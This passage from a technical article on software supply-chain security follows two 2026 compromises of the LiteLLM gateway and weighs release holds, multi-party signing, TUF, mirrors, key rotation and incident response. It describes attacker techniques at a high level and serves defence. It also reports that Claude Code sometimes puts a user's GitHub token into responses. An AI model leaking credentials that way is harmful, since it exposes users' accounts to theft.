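| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | Too short | Too short |
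| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | About nine months | Too short | Too short |

For the four releases from 2026, the extra six days would have made no difference. But the March malware was unusually easy to notice because it crashed computers. Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival gateway, suggests in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that it could otherwise have gone undetected for days or weeks. A seven-day hold allows more time to detect malware with fewer bugs. A hold long enough to catch the XZ Utils backdoor would leave known flaws unfixed for more than a month, which few companies could accept.

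A hold also depends on somebody removing the bad release before the hold expires. GHAPPIER's version was the newest for only 35 minutes before another replaced it. If it stayed on npm, an installer with a one-day hold would still have selected it during a 35-minute window one day later.

In October, several security firms spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. The package stayed on PyPI for another 98 minutes, and a three-day hold on new releases would have protected a company during that time. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* objects that if everyone waits three days, the first victim will just notice the attack three days later. This objection has some force for the March attack, which a victim discovered, but such firms examine new releases as they appear and don't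 need a victim to alert them.

The objection is stronger for obscure packages. Security firms have good commercial reasons to watch LiteLLM, but perhaps nobody will examine a small date-handling package until someone installs it, so the company has to examine that package itself.

Python's installers can now hold back new releases. uv accepts a relative period such as three days. pip 26.0 accepts a fixed date, and PyPI announced relative periods for version 26.1. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits three days by default, but this delays only its own proposals and doesn't protect a build job that installs the newest version directly. The Python settings don't cover container images or model files, whose publication dates the company has to track separately.

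### When a security fix can't wait

A hold on new releases delays security fixes as well as malware. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw in its API key check that let an attacker insert database commands, and another that could let strangers use some management functions without logging in. A company with a seven-day hold would have kept each flaw for an extra week.

The delay has also become more dangerous. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) explains that anyone can now ask an AI model to study the changes in a public release and identify the flaw they fix. LiteLLM therefore assumes that attacks begin when it publishes a fix, even if it hasn't yet published a warning.

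Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip the hold by default for security updates. But they generally need a published advisory to recognise one, and LiteLLM released its database fix before it published the advisory. Until the advisory appeared, an update tool would probably have treated the fix as routine and held it back, while attackers could already read it.

Exceptions to the hold create their own risk. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice on 15 October to patch LiteLLM immediately. The malicious release came six days later. Anyone who had switched off the hold to install the patch and forgotten to switch it back on could have installed the malware. An exception should name one exact version and expire after use. pip lets a user lift the hold for a single command, but that also lifts it for the package's dependencies unless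 a lockfile fixes their versions.

LiteLLM took a different approach that month. On 6 October it completed a fix for a critical flaw that affected only deployments with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach such a gateway over the network could become its administrator and, in some configurations, then run any code on the machine. LiteLLM gave enterprise customers the fix through a private registry and published it three weeks later.

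The customers had time to upgrade before attackers could study the fix, but Jensen and colleagues report that engineers had to build, test and publish every release twice. The arrangement ran a week longer than planned because LiteLLM struggled to make sure that every affected customer had heard of the fix and applied it. Private distribution also weakens a hold, since outside researchers can't download the release to examine it.

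The support assistant's company can delay updates more safely by blocking all connections to the gateway except the assistant's, which is the only one needed. A stranger on the internet then can't exploit a flaw like the one from 6 October. With that block in place, I would be comfortable in the company's position holding routine updates for three to seven days. A company whose gateway faces the public needs an engineer who can review an urgent fix within hours.

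### New files on old releases

A Python release often contains several files for different systems. Until July 2026, a publisher could add files to a release years after it came out. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious build to a version that many companies had pinned, and an installer might have selected it over the original. Pinning the original file's hash, rather than only the version number, would have blocked the new file.

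PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced a limit that stops attackers from adding malicious files to older releases. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method. It revived the idea for the limit after the March compromises of LiteLLM and telnyx, and merged the change on 8 July.

The rule causes some inconvenience because maintainers sometimes add a file to an old release to support a new version of Python. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, 56 had done so for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. A wider count in the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found that 1,295 projects had added any file that late since the start of 2025, which suggested that two or three projects a day would get the new error. Those projects can publish a new version instead.

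An attacker can still add a file during the first 14 days, or publish a new version as both LiteLLM attackers did. PyPI also warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers have no standard way to check whether a release is closed.

### Several signers

LiteLLM's two-person approval failed in October because the attacker had both engineers' tokens. That failure is good evidence against the confidence Mozilla.ai expressed after the March attack, when it wrote that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish malware through its own pipeline.

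Requiring several signatures can still help. Suppose a supplier has three signers, and its customers accept a release only if two of them have signed it. If each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that thieves get at least two is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If one administrator can replace the signers, and the administrator's account also has a 1% chance of being stolen, the total risk rises to about 1.03%, nearly all of it from that account. These figures are invented, but LiteLLM had the same weakness, because its GitHub owner could override the approval rule.

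Independent signers need separate devices and accounts, and nobody should be able to change the signing rule alone. The customer's software should count the signatures itself. Each signer also has to examine the release, since two people who sign whatever the pipeline produces will both sign any malware it contains. Examining releases takes time, and a supplier under pressure to publish fixes may relax the rule, as LiteLLM did.

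The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software updates, divides the signing work into four roles:

| Role | What its keys sign | What a thief with only those keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role and the number of signatures each needs | Replace the other roles' keys |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of approved files | Approve a malicious file, if the other roles then publish the new list |
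| Snapshot | The current version of each list of files | Very little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot, with a short expiry date | Hide new updates from users |

The supplier has several people hold the root keys offline and rarely uses them. The timestamp key has to stay online because it is used often, but someone who steals it can't use it to approve new files. A customer's software remembers the version numbers it has seen and refuses older ones, which stops a mirror from presenting an old release with a known flaw as the newest.

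TUF would have helped in October only if people outside the release pipeline had held the targets keys. A pipeline that signs its own list of files will also sign whatever an attacker makes it build. Keeping those keys offline means someone has to sign every release by hand, which is hard for a project that publishes fixes daily.

### Independent rebuilds and private mirrors

An independent rebuilder recompiles the source and compares the result with the published file. The rebuilder has to fetch the official source independently, use a separate build system, and publish its result through an account the supplier can't control. In October, someone who rebuilt LiteLLM from the source named in the container's build record would have used the attacker's lookalike repository and might have reproduced the malware.

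Comparing the package's contents with the official source takes less work and would have been enough here, since TecnoAndroid reports that the attacker only added three files. Neither method detects malicious code in the official source.

Mozilla.ai recommends that a company run a private mirror, which is a registry for its own machines that serves only versions the company has vetted. An engineer examines each release and copies the exact file to the mirror, and the build machines can't download from anywhere else. A malicious release then has to get past the engineer's review before any machine can install it.

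Many mirrors have a mode that fetches any missing package from the public registry on request, and in that mode the mirror adds no review. A mirror is an independent check only if it has its own administrator accounts and build jobs cannot write to it. The company also has to watch for withdrawn releases, because a malicious file on its mirror will stay there after PyPI removes the original.

LiteLLM runs its private registry itself. Customers who used it escaped the October malware, but an attacker with enough access to LiteLLM could presumably target that registry too.

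### Limiting what an admitted component can reach

If a malicious release gets through, the damage depends on which credentials it can read and which addresses it can contact. The scope of the supplier's own credentials also matters, as the October attack showed. Wang reports that LiteLLM's team had given its agent platform the owner's GitHub token, although the platform needed a token only to propose code changes. A token limited to proposing changes in one repository would not have let the attacker disable the release repository's restrictions.

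Short-lived credentials also help. Any stolen AWS credentials that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time the October attacker tested them. This protection fails if the malware keeps running and can collect replacements. The October malware could have done this, because it included a loader that checked every hour for new code to run.

Restricting outbound network access could have stopped both the theft and the loader. The malware sent stolen data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's, and a gateway allowed to contact only its two models couldn't have reached that domain. A list of known malicious addresses would probably have missed a new domain. Build machines are harder to restrict because they need registries and code hosts, which attackers can also use. Someone has to maintain the list of permitted addresses, and a missing entry can break the service.

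Build tools and release systems should not share secrets. After March, LiteLLM put validation and release in different repositories, as Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. But the October attacker had owner access to both. Real separation requires different administrators, or at least a release system that a repository owner can't change alone.

### An old key with a cut-off date

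Signatures made with a stolen signing key still verify after the supplier replaces the key. Many of them are on genuine older releases, but the thief can also use the stolen key to sign a new file and backdate the signature. A verifier therefore needs a signing date that the thief can't choose.

LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* gives different instructions for each period:

| When LiteLLM published the image | What to check |
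|---|---|
| Before version 1.83.0 | There is no signature |
| From version 1.83.0 until the malicious release on 21 October 2026 | The old key |
| From 24 October to 15 November | The new key |
| From version 1.111.0-dev.3, on 15 November | A keyless signature from the release workflow |

LiteLLM replaced the old signing key on 23 October, but it tells users to stop trusting that key as of 21 October, the date of the malicious release. A company could reasonably choose an earlier date, because the attacker was able to take secrets from LiteLLM's build system from 10 October, and the key may have been among them. LiteLLM considers all versions before 1.107.0 safe, but a cautious company could compare images from 10 to 21 October with their source before accepting them.

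A version number can't replace the date. LiteLLM still maintained older release lines, so it published version 1.103.10 on 27 October, after the malicious 1.107.0. If a company trusted the old key for every version below 1.107.0, someone who had stolen the key could sign a fake 1.103.11 and the company would accept it.

The date inside an image isn't reliable either, because whoever builds the image can set it, so a transparency log's timestamp is more reliable. LiteLLM's command for checking the old key has no cut-off date, so the company has to compare the log's date with the cut-off separately. The simplest solution is for the company to keep a list of the digests it verified before the attack, allow those exact images, and remove the old key from its policy.

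Leaving an old key in place can undo the benefit of a new one. In the Kubernetes tool that LiteLLM recommends, an image passes if it has a valid signature from any one of the listed signers. LiteLLM therefore tells users to remove its second key once all their images have keyless signatures.

Users also need a safe way to learn the new key. LiteLLM announced it through a commit on GitHub, where the attacker had just held owner access. GitHub did not show that commit as verified at first, but did by 30 October, when LiteLLM also added the key's fingerprint to its incident post. With TUF, the holders of the offline root keys could have vouched for the replacement without relying on GitHub.

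### Whether keyless signing would have stopped the attack

Since moving to keyless signing, LiteLLM has had no stored signing key for anyone to steal. But Google's Binary Authorization can't check keyless signatures, so LiteLLM directs customers who use it to other tools.

Keyless signing would almost certainly not have stopped the October attack. LiteLLM tells users to require a signature from the release workflow on the main branch of its project-releaser repository. The attacker changed that repository and ran a release from it. If the attacker had used the main branch, the certificate would have contained the identity that users expected.

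Keyless signing would have left better evidence. The attacker used one engineer's account to delete the workflow records, according to Help Net Security. A keyless certificate identifies the workflow run and the commit behind it, and the attacker couldn't have deleted the copy of the certificate in the public log.

Revocation would also have worked differently, because there would have been no key to replace and the workflow's name would have been the same before and after the attack. Customers would have had to reject the malicious digests, or every signature logged while the attacker had control. LiteLLM could have moved its releases to a workflow with a new name, but customers would then have had to update their policies.

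### Demoting a supplier

Suppose the support assistant's company learns that its gateway supplier has published malware. It can then work through these steps:

1. **Freeze updates.** The company blocks new releases from the supplier at its mirror and in its admission check. Systems that run an older approved digest can usually continue, which gives the engineers time to investigate.

2. **Find the affected systems.** A component inventory lists each component's exact version and digest, the machines that ran it and when, its dependencies, and the credentials within its reach. It has to include build jobs that ran for only a few minutes. menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that the word "latest" in a deployment file doesn't show which image ran, so the company needs the digest from its launch records.

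3. **Isolate them.** Engineers cut the network connections of affected machines and save a copy for investigation. They shouldn't run pip to look for the package, because pip starts Python, which would set off the October malware again. IT-Administrator reports LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files from the command line and stop the background process. Finding no such files doesn't prove that a machine is clean.

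4. **Replace the credentials.** The company does this from a clean machine, starting with credentials that can publish software or create other credentials. If isolation will take hours, it should revoke them immediately and replace them again afterwards. It then tests each old credential to confirm that it no longer works, a check that would have revealed LiteLLM's forgotten master key in May.

5. **Rebuild.** The company starts from a clean system and installs a known good version by digest. An older version may bring back an old flaw. On 22 October, security researchers named 1.106.2 as the most recent safe version, but the public fix for the critical enterprise flaw came only in 1.106.5, five days later. An enterprise customer who installed the public 1.106.2 would have removed the malware and kept that flaw.

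Logs can also contain credentials that need replacing. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, and LiteLLM may then log that response. In a separate incident in March, LiteLLM found that one of its features could write API keys to logs in plain text.

A good inventory makes the first hours much easier. On the day of the March attack, the security company Dropzone AI found that none of its systems contained the malicious package and began replacing sensitive credentials as a precaution. Dropzone AI's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) announced the result less than eleven hours after the first malicious upload.

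### Restoring the tier

The company should decide what would restore a supplier's tier before engineers start asking for the supplier's next release. The supplier should at least have published a settled account of how the attacker got in, since the attacker may still have access even after a clean release. Wang replaced LiteLLM's first explanation in October after two days, and a company that had accepted the original would have looked for the wrong fix.

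The other conditions should address the cause. For LiteLLM after October, the company could ask the project to confirm that it had revoked every exposed credential and to show that no single GitHub account could still both change the release rules and publish. It could then compare several new releases with their source. An outside audit would help if it covered the release system. After March, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its gateway software, but a review of that code would not necessarily have found a live master key on another system.

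Restoring a supplier's tier doesn't require restoring all its permissions. The company can accept LiteLLM's signature again and still keep the spending caps, the restricted network and the hold period, because the gateway will hold the same API keys as before.
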